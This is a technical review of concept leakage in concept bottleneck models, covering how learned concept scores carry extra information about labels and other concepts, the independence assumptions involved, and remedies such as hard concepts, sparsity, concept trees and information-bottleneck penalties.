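# Reducing concept leakage in concept bottleneck models, and the assumption that concepts are independent

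## What concept bottleneck models are and what leaks

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that predicts in two steps. It first estimates which of a fixed list of human-named properties, called concepts, are present in an input such as a photograph. It then predicts a label from those estimates alone. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might be "black wings" or "hooked bill", and the label would be the species. CBMs are part of interpretable machine learning, which tries to make the workings of models open to human inspection. Unlike an ordinary image classifier, whose many internal values have no names, a CBM gives the user a short list of named scores to read, check against the picture and correct.

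All of this depends on each score measuring only the concept it is named after, and often it does not. The score for "black wings" may also contain information about the bird's bill, size or species, and the second step of the model will use that information if doing so lowers its error. Researchers use the term concept leakage for information in a learned concept score beyond what the true concept carries. Many methods now exist to reduce it. Some assume that the concepts are statistically independent of one another, which is a strong assumption and easy to confuse with two others.

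### Encoder, label predictor and interventions

Models that predict concepts first and then labels existed by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the idea by showing a simple way to turn almost any deep network into a concept bottleneck model (CBM), by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that trains each unit to match its concept. The concept encoder g maps an input x to concept scores ĉ = g(x), and the label predictor f maps those scores to a predicted label ŷ = f(ĉ). Training needs examples with both concept labels c and a final label y, but at test time the model needs only x.

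Koh and colleagues used two datasets that recur in the later literature. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, and they used 112 of its yes/no attributes as concepts. The annotations of single photographs were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every photograph of a crow counts as showing black wings. The other dataset contains 36,369 knee X-rays. Its label is a four-level grade of osteoarthritis, and its ten concepts are clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, which radiologists graded for each image.

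There are three ways to train the two parts. Independent training fits the encoder to the true concepts and, separately, fits the label predictor to the true concepts and labels. (The word describes the training procedure and has nothing to do with statistical independence between concepts.) Sequential training fits the encoder first and then fits the predictor to the encoder's outputs. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising, over all training examples,

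L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where L_Y measures the error on the label, L_C the error on each concept j, and the weight λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ shrinks to zero the concept labels lose all influence and an ordinary network remains. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. On CUB, where Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01, the jointly trained model misclassified 19.9% of the birds, against about 24% for the other two schemes and 17.5% for an ordinary network. They explained the advantage of joint training by its freedom to modify the concepts in favour of the label. On the X-rays the CBMs did at least as well as the ordinary network.

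The form in which the scores reach the label predictor also matters. An encoder normally produces real numbers, either probabilities or the unbounded values (logits) that a sigmoid function turns into probabilities. A soft CBM passes these numbers to the predictor, while a hard CBM passes only binary values. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a hard CBM whose predictor trains on true binary concepts. At test time, the model averages its predictions over possible combinations of concepts, weighting each combination by its estimated probability.

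CBMs differ from other interpretable models mainly in that users can intervene on their concepts. A user who sees that the model has misjudged a concept can replace the score with the correct value, and the label predictor then recomputes its output. Koh and colleagues simulated this with the true concept labels. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts lowered the root mean square error (RMSE) of the grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model gained most once all ten concepts were correct, which makes sense because its predictor had trained on true concept values. But in a jointly trained X-ray model with a low λ of 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grade slightly less accurate, because the predictor had come to rely on something in the scores other than the concepts.

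### How a score can carry more than its concept

In a dataset of equal numbers of crows and ravens, every bird has black wings, so the true value of that concept is always "yes" and doesn't help tell the species apart. But if the encoder outputs 0.71 for every crow and 0.79 for every raven, a label predictor with a threshold of 0.75 classifies every bird correctly, even though a person would read both values as "yes".

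Joint training rewards this. With the usual cross-entropy loss, scores of 0.71 and 0.79 give an average concept loss of 0.29, against 0.01 if the encoder gave every bird 0.99. At λ = 0.01, the difference adds less than 0.003 to the total loss, while the label loss drops from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to nearly zero. The total loss would fall even at λ = 1. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99 could encode the same information with almost no reduction in concept accuracy, so high concept accuracy is poor evidence against leakage. Havasi and colleagues describe a similar case where the order of two scores, "fur" and "tail", separates cats from dogs although both animals have both. They also note that setting a score to 1 during an intervention erases this information, so a correct concept value can make the label prediction worse.

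Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) were the first to test such doubts, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained knee X-ray models with a single concept in the bottleneck and compared them with a "concept oracle", which predicts the grade from the true value of that concept. If the bottleneck worked, the models should do little better than the oracle. The oracle's RMSE ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, but the jointly trained models reached 0.44 to 0.50. With all ten concepts, joint training only improved this to 0.42. The other nine concepts added little because a single unit could carry most of the information the predictor needed.

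Margeloiu and colleagues found the other two training schemes close to the oracle, and concluded that independent training may be the only one that achieves the goals of CBMs. However, the sequential models had a lower error than the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, and even the independently trained models did so on six, by up to 0.05. This is probably because the encoder outputs a real number where the radiologist gave a whole grade, and a value between two grades gives the predictor extra information.

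Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a given score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. This evidence is weaker, because they suspected that saliency methods are poorly suited to CBMs, and *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) traces part of the problem to CUB, where all photographs of a species share one set of concept labels. A crow whose wings are out of view is still labeled as having black wings, and an encoder can only predict that label correctly by using other parts of the image.

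Leakage can also occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder on handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data. The true concepts were therefore "no" for every image. The encoder never saw the label, which was whether the digit was odd or even. A predictor trained afterwards on the two soft scores still got 69% right, where chance is 50%. This is possible because each score reflects how far an input lies from the encoder's boundary between yes and no, so the scores preserve some of the relative positions of inputs on the same side.

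Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) reproduced the effect in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, using four clouds of points in a plane, placed so that the concept gives no information about the label. A simple classifier recovered the label 86% of the time from the soft scores and 50% of the time from scores converted to yes or no.

### Two kinds of excess information

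Concept-task leakage occurs when a concept score contains excess information about the label, as in the example of the crows and ravens. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the score contains excess information about another concept, as when the score for "black wings" predicts the colour of the bill more reliably than the true wing colour would.

Mutual information makes "excess" precise. Written I(A;B), it is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B, and it is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent. In the definitions of Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, with Cᵢ for the true concept, Ĉᵢ for its learned score and Y for the label, there is

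- concept-task leakage when I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y)
- inter-concept leakage when I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ) for some other concept j.

For the crows and ravens I(Cᵢ;Y) is zero and I(Ĉᵢ;Y) is one bit, the whole of the label.

The right-hand sides of these inequalities are the information that the true concepts carry, and only information beyond that counts as leakage. If birds with black wings mostly have black bills, then even a perfect score for "black wings" carries a lot of information about the bill, as it should. A method that treats every statistical relation between two scores as a fault in effect sets the right-hand side to zero, which is correct only if the true concepts are unrelated.

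Some papers use a different quantity. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) measure how much information all scores together add about the label once the true concepts are known, I(Y;Ĉ|C). *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the same formula with hard concepts as the reference. Neither version detects when a score only repeats what another concept already contains.

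### Three assumptions under similar names

Papers on CBMs often speak of "independence" without saying which kind. At least three separate assumptions are in play.

**Marginal independence** means that p(c) = ∏ p(cᵢ) across the data, so knowing one concept gives no information about another. This is a claim about the world, or at least the dataset, and anyone with the concept labels can check it.

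**Conditional independence given the input** means that once the input is known, knowing one concept gives no further information about the others, so p(c|x) = ∏ p(cᵢ|x). This assumption is built into a standard encoder, which outputs one probability per concept and is trained with a loss that adds up one term per concept. This amounts to treating the joint probability of the concepts as the product of their individual probabilities.

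A concept set is **complete** if it contains all the information the input has about the label, so that I(Y;X|C) = 0. Havasi and colleagues call this the Markovian assumption.

It is easy to slide from conditional to marginal independence, but the step is invalid. Suppose half of the photographs show crows, with black wings and a black bill, and half show great egrets, with white wings and a yellow bill. All the pictures are sharp. Given any one of them, both concepts are certain, nothing remains for one to reveal about the other, and the product formula holds exactly. Across the dataset the two concepts are as dependent as they can be. "Black wings" and "black bill" each occur in half of the pictures, so under marginal independence they would occur together in a quarter, and in fact they do so in half. More generally, when concepts are independent given the input,

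Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) = Cov( p(Cᵢ=1|X), p(Cⱼ=1|X) )

and the right-hand side is zero only if the two probabilities do not rise and fall together from one input to the next. Here it is 1/4, the maximum for two yes/no variables. An encoder with a separate output for each concept can therefore represent strongly correlated concepts without difficulty, provided that the input settles them.

Conditional independence can fail when the input does not determine the concepts. Suppose a blurred photograph is equally likely to show a species with black wings and a black bill or a species with neither. The encoder should output 0.5 for each concept, but the product formula then gives a probability of 0.25 to a bird with black wings and a bill of another colour, which matches neither species. Havasi and colleagues give the example of "fur" and "scales", which exclude each other, and add that a soft CBM can learn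 to account for this from the probabilities, while a hard CBM cannot. Marginal independence does not imply conditional independence either. Two fair coin tosses are independent, but if we learn only that they match, the result of the first determines the second.

Of the three, completeness has the closest tie to concept-task leakage. The encoder computes its scores from the input alone, so the scores cannot add more about the label than the input does:

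I(Y;Ĉ|C) ≤ I(Y;X|C)

The right-hand side is the most information about the label that the scores, taken together, can leak. It is zero if the concepts are complete and positive if they are incomplete. It was large for the one-concept X-ray models and for the digit model whose two concepts never occurred. Makonnen and colleagues describe completeness as an implicit assumption of CBMs and say leakage arises where that assumption fails. Espinosa Zarlenga regards incompleteness as normal in real datasets, since annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need.

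A synthetic experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows that a CBM can leak even when the true concepts are marginally independent, if its concept set is incomplete. They generated data from three independent concepts, each indicating whether a hidden number is positive, and set the label to "yes" when at least two of the three numbers were positive. One CBM, trained jointly, had units for only two of the concepts. A predictor given only the true values of those two can reach an AUC of at most 0.875, because they disagree half of the time and the label is then a coin toss. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The CBM reached 0.999, and each of its two units also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

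A second model in the same experiment had a complete concept set, with a unit for each of the three concepts. Its units still predicted one another's concepts with AUCs above 0.6. A complete set prevents the scores, taken together, from containing extra information about the label, but one concept's score can still contain information about another concept.

### Which model assumes what

Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, list a "strict concept independence assumption" among the main weaknesses of CBMs and say that these models assume concepts are mutually independent. However, the standard model assumes only that concepts are conditionally independent given the input.

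| Model | Marginal independence | Conditional independence given the input | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft CBM of Koh and colleagues | Not assumed | Built into the encoder | Accuracy can survive without it, through leakage |
| Standard hard CBM | Not assumed | Built into the encoder | Accuracy suffers without it |
| Extended hard CBM of Havasi and colleagues | Not assumed | Dropped: each concept prediction also depends on earlier ones | Dropped: extra units carry what the concepts lack |

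The loss used by Koh and colleagues does not penalise correlated scores, and their concepts for CUB are plainly dependent. For example, "red wings" and "black wings" are separate yes/no concepts, and they corrected such groups together in their interventions. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* takes an intermediate approach. It uses a single loss term for each group of mutually exclusive concepts, so it still assumes conditional independence between groups but not within them.

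Mahinpei and colleagues trace the failures they observed to the flexibility of soft scores, and add only that hard concepts do not remove the problem entirely. Makonnen and colleagues also read them as saying that hard concepts leak, but less than soft ones. Sinha and Zhang's survey also wrongly cites them for the finding that hard concepts leak significantly more.

Some remedies for leakage do assume marginal independence. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, observe that most remedies are heuristic. For example, they encourage scores to be sparse or orthogonal to one another, without any proof that the right concepts result. The paper names two exceptions, both by Marconato and colleagues. GlanceNets, from 2022, first learn a representation in which each part responds to one underlying factor of the data, and then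 match those parts to the concepts, but they assume that the concepts are independent in the dataset. An approach from 2023 allows some dependence but requires interventions on the process that generates the data, with annotations for them. This is much more demanding than correcting a score at test time, because it requires examples in which someone or something has deliberately changed one underlying factor.

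Mistakes also do the most harm when concepts depend on one another. Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on pictures from Switzerland and learns to associate "cow" with mountains. The score looks accurate until the model is shown a cow on flat land. The heuristic remedies leave open whether a model can provably learn the right concepts when those concepts are dependent and nobody can intervene on the world that produced the data. Fokkema and colleagues answer this question with a method that matches concepts to causal variables that another algorithm has already learned from the data.

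## Limiting how much each concept can carry

The most direct answer to leakage is to leave a score no room for anything except its concept. Suppose the score Ĉⱼ depends on the input only through the true concept Cⱼ, so that I(Ĉⱼ;X|Cⱼ) = 0. Then, for the label Y and for every other concept Cᵢ,

I(Ĉⱼ;Y) ≤ I(Cⱼ;Y) and I(Ĉⱼ;Cᵢ) ≤ I(Cⱼ;Cᵢ)

which rules out both concept-task leakage and inter-concept leakage. The argument assumes nothing about how the concepts relate to one another, and this is the best reason for taking this route. A closed score for "black wings" may predict the colour of the bill as well as the true wing colour does, but no better, so nobody has to pretend that wings and bills are unrelated.

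A useful score can fully meet the condition only if the inputs determine the concept. Suppose a blurred photograph leaves open whether a bird's wings are black. The encoder receives only the photograph, so its output cannot depend on the true answer. Under the condition, the outputs for birds with black wings would then have to follow the same distribution as the outputs for birds without them, and the score would contain no information about whether the wings are black. When the inputs leave the concept uncertain, a score that reflects this uncertainty also carries information about the input beyond the concept.

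### Hiding the label from the encoder

Joint training rewards an encoder for adding label information to its scores, so an obvious remedy is to train the encoder without the label, as sequential and independent training do. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this remedy in their digit experiment, where a predictor got 69% right using the scores of an encoder trained without the label.

They traced the result to the geometry of the images. The first principal component, the direction along which the images vary most, alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. The scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5" had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with an image's position along that direction, so ranking the images by these scores preserved much of what separates odd digits from even ones.

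A second experiment used points in a plane with three mutually exclusive concepts and a yes/no label whose boundary cut across them. A network that received the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 95.9% when the network instead received scores from an encoder trained without the label, close to the 99.3% of a network that received the points themselves. The encoder had distorted the plane only slightly. When Mahinpei and colleagues passed its outputs through a sigmoid, which compresses extreme values, accuracy fell to 89.5%. The concepts and the label were the same in all of these runs, so the accuracy of a soft CBM doesn't reliably show how much its concepts matter for the label. In their medical example, a predicted probability of "increased tremors" might predict Parkinson's disease very well in a dataset where tremors themselves do not.

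Independent training goes further than sequential training by training the label predictor only on true concept values, so the predictor cannot learn to use extra information encoded in the decimals of a concept score. The scores still contain this information, and a second model trained on them could use it.

### Cutting scores to yes or no

A score that is either yes or no carries at most one bit. Lockhart and colleagues regard leakage as purely a symptom of soft scores, and say that thresholding them prevents it completely. They repeated the digit experiment with "is a 3" and "is a 4" as the concepts. Without any 3s or 4s in the data, accuracy was 67% with soft scores and 50.5% with hard ones. With those digits included, the hard model reached 59.6%, and the soft model reached 64.2%, which is more than the true concepts allow. About a fifth of the images are 3s or 4s, for which the concepts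 determine whether the digit is odd or even. The other digits are half odd and half even, so the best possible accuracy from the true concepts is about 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

Thresholding also discards the encoder's uncertainty, which can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the two values of the concept overlap completely for one label and are well separated for the other, so the label can be predicted easily from the encoder's uncertainty. Accuracy was 99.7% with soft scores and 51.9% with hard scores.

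Their remedy is Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, and runs the same input through the network many times. Lockhart and colleagues rounded each result to yes or no and used the share of yes votes as the score. With this score, accuracy was 95.2% on the dataset with overlapping concepts and stayed at chance on the earlier four clouds of points, where the concept gives no information about the label. When they averaged the soft outputs of the same runs instead, accuracy on the four clouds rose to 84%, which means information was leaking again. The votes probably work better because all runs agree on any point far from the boundary, so the score is the same however far away the point lies.

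The votes remove either all leakage or only part of it, depending on how leakage is defined. If the concept is as uninformative in the overlapping dataset as in the four clouds, then an accuracy of 95% comes entirely from information that the true concept lacks, which is concept-task leakage under the mutual-information definition. Lockhart and colleagues count this information as legitimate because users can understand "unsure". That seems reasonable, but it lets the model use doubt about a bird's wings as evidence for a species.

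Hard scores can also leak through their errors. If an encoder outputs "no" for black wings on every raven and "yes" on every crow, although both have black wings, that one bit is enough to separate the two. This kind of leakage is visible because it lowers concept accuracy, whereas information hidden in the decimals of soft scores need not. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) compared several CBMs on CUB with an impurity score, which rises when the learned scores predict one another's concepts better than the true concepts do. Jointly trained models scored 4.69 with soft concepts and 4.31 with hard ones, only a small improvement.

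A limit of one bit per concept also becomes weaker as concepts are added. Mahinpei and colleagues took 500 images each of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, drew random hyperplanes through pixel space, and defined each concept by which side of a hyperplane an image fell on. Although these concepts have no meaning, a model that used them to predict whether a digit was odd or even became more accurate as concepts were added, even with hard values. With soft scores, it was more accurate at every number of concepts and approached the 99% accuracy of a similar network that predicted from the pixels.

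This happens because k yes/no answers can divide the images into as many as 2ᵏ groups, and with enough groups, most contain mainly odd or mainly even digits. Strictly speaking, the hard values do not leak, since they contain no more information than the true values of these strange concepts. Still, the experiment shows that high accuracy through a bottleneck does not mean the concepts are meaningful. Mahinpei and colleagues add that the effect of hard concepts may depend on data as simple as handwritten digits, which vary in relatively few ways.

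### Sparsity and random concepts

Large concept sets are now common because many recent CBMs do not need concept labels. They use a vision-language model such as CLIP, which maps images and phrases to vectors in the same space. The score for a concept such as "black wings" is the similarity between the image's vector and the phrase's vector, so adding a concept only requires another phrase.

In the simplest of these models, the scores are C·v, where v is the image vector with d entries and C is a matrix with one row per concept. A linear label predictor W then outputs W·C·v. If there are at least d concepts and their rows point in sufficiently different directions, W can be chosen to make W·C equal to any linear classifier. The choice of concept phrases then has no effect on what the model can compute. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) calls this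 the linearity problem. Models of this kind reached over 85% accuracy on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with random strings of letters as concepts, and also with terms from Roman law. Tapli and colleagues insert a non-linear layer into the concept encoder so that W and C no longer merge into one matrix. This can hardly prevent leakage in general, though, since the non-linear encoders of Mahinpei and colleagues also leaked.

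A more common response is sparsity. *Clarity* (2026) distinguishes methods that make the concept scores sparse, so that few concepts are active for any image, from methods that make the weights between concepts and classes sparse, so that each class depends on few concepts. Srivastava et al. (2024) found that a dense linear predictor on top of an untrained concept layer recovers the accuracy of an ordinary network once the number of concepts approaches d, and that the effect weakens as the predictor becomes sparser. According to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), other studies found that about d/2 random words were enough. Sparsity also tends to lower accuracy, so comparing two CBMs by accuracy alone can favour the one that leaks more.

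Sparsity limits how many scores a class can use, but not what each score contains. A single score was enough to separate crows from ravens, and in the knee X-ray models of Margeloiu and colleagues, one concept gave nearly the same accuracy as ten.

In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) build sparsity into the model's structure. They average the CLIP vectors of each class, cluster the averages into a tree, and give each branching point its own small set of concepts. An image of a cat first goes to "animal" rather than "vehicle", then to a group of domestic animals, and then to "cat". At each branching point, a linear predictor turns the local concept scores into a probability for each branch. The probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, adjusted by a learned factor for that class. In an ordinary, or "flat", CBM, the same image activated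 "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". In the tree, these concepts belong to a branch that the image does not enter.

Their theoretical result is about how many random concepts a model needs to keep its classes separable. They assume that the image vectors of the classes are linearly separable in d dimensions.

- In a flat CBM, a number of random concepts of order d is enough to preserve this separation with high probability. By then the scores determine the image vector, up to a linear transformation.
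- In a tree with m branching points, each point has to separate its own branches with its own concepts. Each needs of the order of d random concepts, so the whole tree needs of the order of m·d.

The same requirement does not apply to meaningful concepts, because a few well-chosen ones can be enough to tell animals from vehicles. Random concepts should therefore help a tree much less than they help a flat model, while meaningful concepts should help both.

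The second half of the result is supported by only an informal argument. Order d is enough to guarantee separation, but classes that lie far apart can remain separable with far fewer random concepts, as Wang and Paschke's experiments show. They used 512-dimensional image vectors and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A flat CBM with only 64 random phrases reached 89.8% accuracy, against 94.6% for a linear classifier on the full vectors. A tree with four branching points and the same 64 phrases in total reached 76.0%. With 64 phrases at every branching point it reached 88.9%, so the predicted factor of m did appear. But with 512 phrases in total, or about 128 per branching point, the tree already reached 90.4%.

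Comparing equal numbers of random and meaningful concepts gives mixed results. The flat model with meaningful concepts in this comparison is LaBo, which uses concepts generated by a language model.

| Dataset | Flat CBM, random | Flat CBM, meaningful | Tree, random | Tree, meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% |
| CUB | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 72.8% | 72.9% | 69.6% | 72.9% |

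On CIFAR-10, the tree depends on the meaning of its concepts far more than the flat model does, and it uses about 7 concepts per class instead of 57. On ImageNet, replacing the tree's concepts with random phrases lowered its accuracy by only three percentage points, even though each of its five branching points had about 200 concepts, well below 512. The tree slows the growth of the problem, but the problem returns when there are enough concepts.

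Some paths through the tree are also hard to accept as explanations. The model correctly recognised a weightlifter performing a "clean and jerk", but one of the concepts it used was "child-sized cleaning tool". Wang and Paschke suspect that the word "clean" in the class name was responsible.

### Spare units for missing information

Leakage is worst when the concept set is incomplete. This suggests adding a few units without concept labels, in the hope that joint training will lead them to encode the information that the named concepts lack.

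Mahinpei and colleagues tested this idea on their task with three independent concepts, where the label is "yes" if at least two are present. A predictor given only two of the concepts can determine the label in the half of cases where they agree and has to guess in the other half, so its accuracy is at most 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 75%.

The limit of 0.875 on the AUC follows in the same way. The predictor has to guess in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases, so a random pair of one "yes" and one "no" case is in the right order three quarters of the time and tied one quarter of the time. A tie counts as half, which adds 0.125 to 0.75. In their appendix, Mahinpei and colleagues put the highest possible accuracy at about 83%, reasoning that two concepts supply two thirds of the information and a guess supplies half of the rest. The correct limit is 75%, and their own network, trained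 on the two true concepts, reached an accuracy of 75% and an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts had an accuracy above 90%, so it exceeded the limit by more than they thought.

Mahinpei and colleagues then added a third, unlabelled unit, which could be expected to learn the missing concept. Over repeated runs it predicted that concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and no weight on the concept loss between 0.001 and 10 made it reliable. They conclude that the unit does not consistently align with the missing concept. But given such a wide spread, the unit probably learned the concept in reverse in some runs, since nothing in the training fixes the direction in which an unlabelled unit represents a concept. A unit with an AUC near 0 ranks the cases in reverse order, so it contains as much information as one with an AUC near 1.

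Their other findings are harder to dismiss. The labelled units still predicted one another's concepts, as they did in the models without a spare unit, and in some runs the spare unit contained information about the labelled concepts. With spare capacity, the model no longer has to put extra information in the labelled units, but joint training does not penalise leakage, so the information can end up in the labelled units, the spare units or both. The spare units also have no names, and *Clarity* describes such a side channel as turning the model into a partial black box. Whether users can still correct the concepts in a hybrid model like this is a separate problem.

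### Penalties on excess information

An information bottleneck is a training objective that rewards a representation for keeping information about one variable and penalises it for keeping anything else about the input. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that ordinary CBMs lack the second half. The concept loss requires each unit to contain its concept, but a unit that also contained the whole photograph would satisfy it equally well. Their Minimal CBM adds the missing penalty. For each training example it maximises

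log q(y|ĉ) + β · Σⱼ log q(cⱼ|ĉⱼ) − γ · Σⱼ KL( p(ĉⱼ|x) ‖ q(ĉⱼ|cⱼ) )

The first term rewards correct labels, as in any classifier. The second, weighted by β, rewards each score ĉⱼ for predicting its own concept. The third term is new and uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the score the encoder produces from the image with a score predicted from the true concept alone. Averaged over the data, this divergence is never smaller than I(Ĉⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the quantity that must be zero for a closed score.

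In practice, the encoder outputs a number for each concept and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. For a yes/no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty is half the squared distance between the encoder's number and the target. The penalty therefore pulls the scores of all crows and ravens towards 3 on "black wings". If a difference of 0.01 remained between the two species, a predictor could tell them apart perfectly from noiseless scores, but with the noise it would identify only about 50.2% of the birds correctly.

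Leakage can lower the average label loss, relative to the best prediction from the true concepts, by at most the sum of the penalties before weighting by γ. Setting γ to at least 1 therefore ensures that leaking label information does not lower the overall objective, which it can still do at smaller values of γ.

Almudévar and colleagues tested Minimal CBMs on five datasets, withholding some properties related to the label. They measured leakage as the share of uncertainty about the withheld properties that the scores remove, beyond what the true concepts explain. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects with known properties, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals. The table compares a plain CBM with a Minimal CBM at the largest of three values of γ.

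| Dataset | Concept accuracy, plain | Leakage, plain | Leakage, minimal | Label accuracy, plain | Label accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 100% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 100% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| AwA2 | 98.1% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |
| CUB | 96.3% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |

On the first two datasets, the penalty eliminated leakage completely. Label accuracy fell sharply, as expected, because the true concepts in those datasets are weak predictors of the label and nearly all of the plain CBM's accuracy came from leakage. Concept accuracy hardly changed on any dataset.

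On CIFAR-10 the penalty barely reduced leakage. Almudévar and colleagues say that leakage is difficult to remove completely for datasets with high variance, and suggest that removal depends on the encoder's capacity. Uncertainty about the concepts may be another reason. If a concept has probability p of being present given the image, the average squared penalty is smallest when the encoder outputs 3(2p − 1). This is the probability on another scale, so when the concept is uncertain, the penalty itself pushes the encoder towards an ordinary soft score. The results fit this explanation, because the datasets with lower concept accuracy also had smaller relative reductions in leakage. This evidence is only suggestive, since there are just five datasets and the margins of error on CUB and AwA2 are wide.

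The leakage measure can also be near zero while the scores contain the whole label, because it tracks the withheld colours of the floor and the walls. At the smallest γ on Shapes3D, it had fallen to 2.5%, yet the model still identified the object's shape, which is the label, every time. The true concepts alone do not contain enough information for accuracy close to that.

A simpler method gave nearly the same label accuracy as the strictest penalty. The extended hard CBM of Havasi and colleagues, which passes on only yes/no values, reached 24.2% on MPI3D and 29.7% on Shapes3D, so it also kept leaked information from the label predictor. The advantage of the penalty is that it removes this information from the internal scores themselves. It also gives clear values to insert during an intervention, 3 or −3, whereas Koh and colleagues had to use the 5th or 95th percentile of the scores seen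 in the data. Correcting several concepts in a plain CBM sometimes increased the error, while Minimal CBMs at the two lower settings of γ gained the most from corrections.

Galliamov and colleagues also use an information bottleneck, with a different objective. With Z for an internal representation that the network computes before the concepts, they maximise

I(Z;Ĉ) + I(Ĉ;Y) − β · I(X;Ĉ)

The first term ties the concept scores to the internal representation, and in training it becomes the usual loss for predicting the true concepts. The second rewards scores that are informative about the label, and the third penalises all information the scores contain about the input. One of the method's two versions estimates the third term directly, and the other replaces it with a bound that can be computed from cross-entropies and the entropy of the concepts.

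The penalty is less selective than the one in Minimal CBMs. Because the scores depend only on the input,

I(X;Ĉ) = I(C;Ĉ) + I(X;Ĉ|C)

where C stands for the true concepts. The first part on the right is what the scores are supposed to contain, and only the second part is excess, but the penalty charges the same price for both. The reward for I(Ĉ;Y) creates a further problem. Information about the species that hides in the score for "black wings" is useful for predicting the label, so a bottleneck that keeps whatever is relevant to the label has a reason to keep it.

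The reported results are still good. For a soft, jointly trained CBM on CUB, the penalty lowered the impurity score from 4.69 to about 2.0 and raised label accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7%. On aPY, another dataset of objects with annotated attributes, accuracy rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. On AwA2 the differences were small and some were negative. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the most predictive half of the CUB concepts, impurity rose to 16.3 without the penalty and to 13.2 with it, so an incomplete concept set affected impurity much more than the penalty did.

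It is unclear whether the penalty works as Galliamov and colleagues intended. A penalty on I(X;Ĉ) should reduce the information a model retains about the input, but they estimated that the penalised CBMs retained more than plain ones. They suggest that plain CBMs compress too much and lose useful features, while the penalised versions first become expressive and then compress selectively. They also tried six values of β, got inconclusive results and settled on 0.5. If the limit on information were responsible for the gains, a stronger limit should have had a clearer effect. The rise in accuracy also casts doubt on this explanation, since closing a leak should lower accuracy wherever the concepts are incomplete, as it did for Minimal CBMs.

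### The meaning of the bit that passes

All of these methods limit how much information a score carries or how many scores are used, but none of them determines what the remaining information is about. In the dataset of crows and great egrets, where black wings always go with a black bill, an encoder can learn "black wings" by looking only at the bill. Its yes/no output matches the true concept on every photograph, so concept accuracy is perfect, I(Ĉⱼ;X|Cⱼ) is zero, and neither kind of leakage occurs. The penalty of a Minimal CBM is also at its minimum, because it compares the score with the concept label and does not depend on where in the image the score came from.

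The mistake appears only on a bird such as the male blackbird, which has black wings and a yellow bill, where the encoder predicts that the wings are not black. In the training data, birds had black wings exactly when they had black bills, so one bit was enough to describe both, and a one-bit limit did not push the encoder to use the wings rather than the bill.

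## Making concept representations independent of one another

Two scores can describe the same thing even when each is limited separately. Another group of methods therefore compares the scores, or the internal values the model computes them from, and trains the model to remove what they share.

Uncorrelated concept scores make a label predictor easier to interpret, most clearly when the predictor is linear. Suppose every score has mean zero and variance one, and no two scores are correlated. The weight that least-squares regression gives to the score ĉⱼ is then Cov(ĉⱼ, y), whichever other scores the model contains. A user can read the weight on "black wings" as the contribution of that score alone. If "black wings" and "black bill" are strongly correlated, shifting weight from one to the other has little effect on the model's predictions, so neither weight means much by itself.

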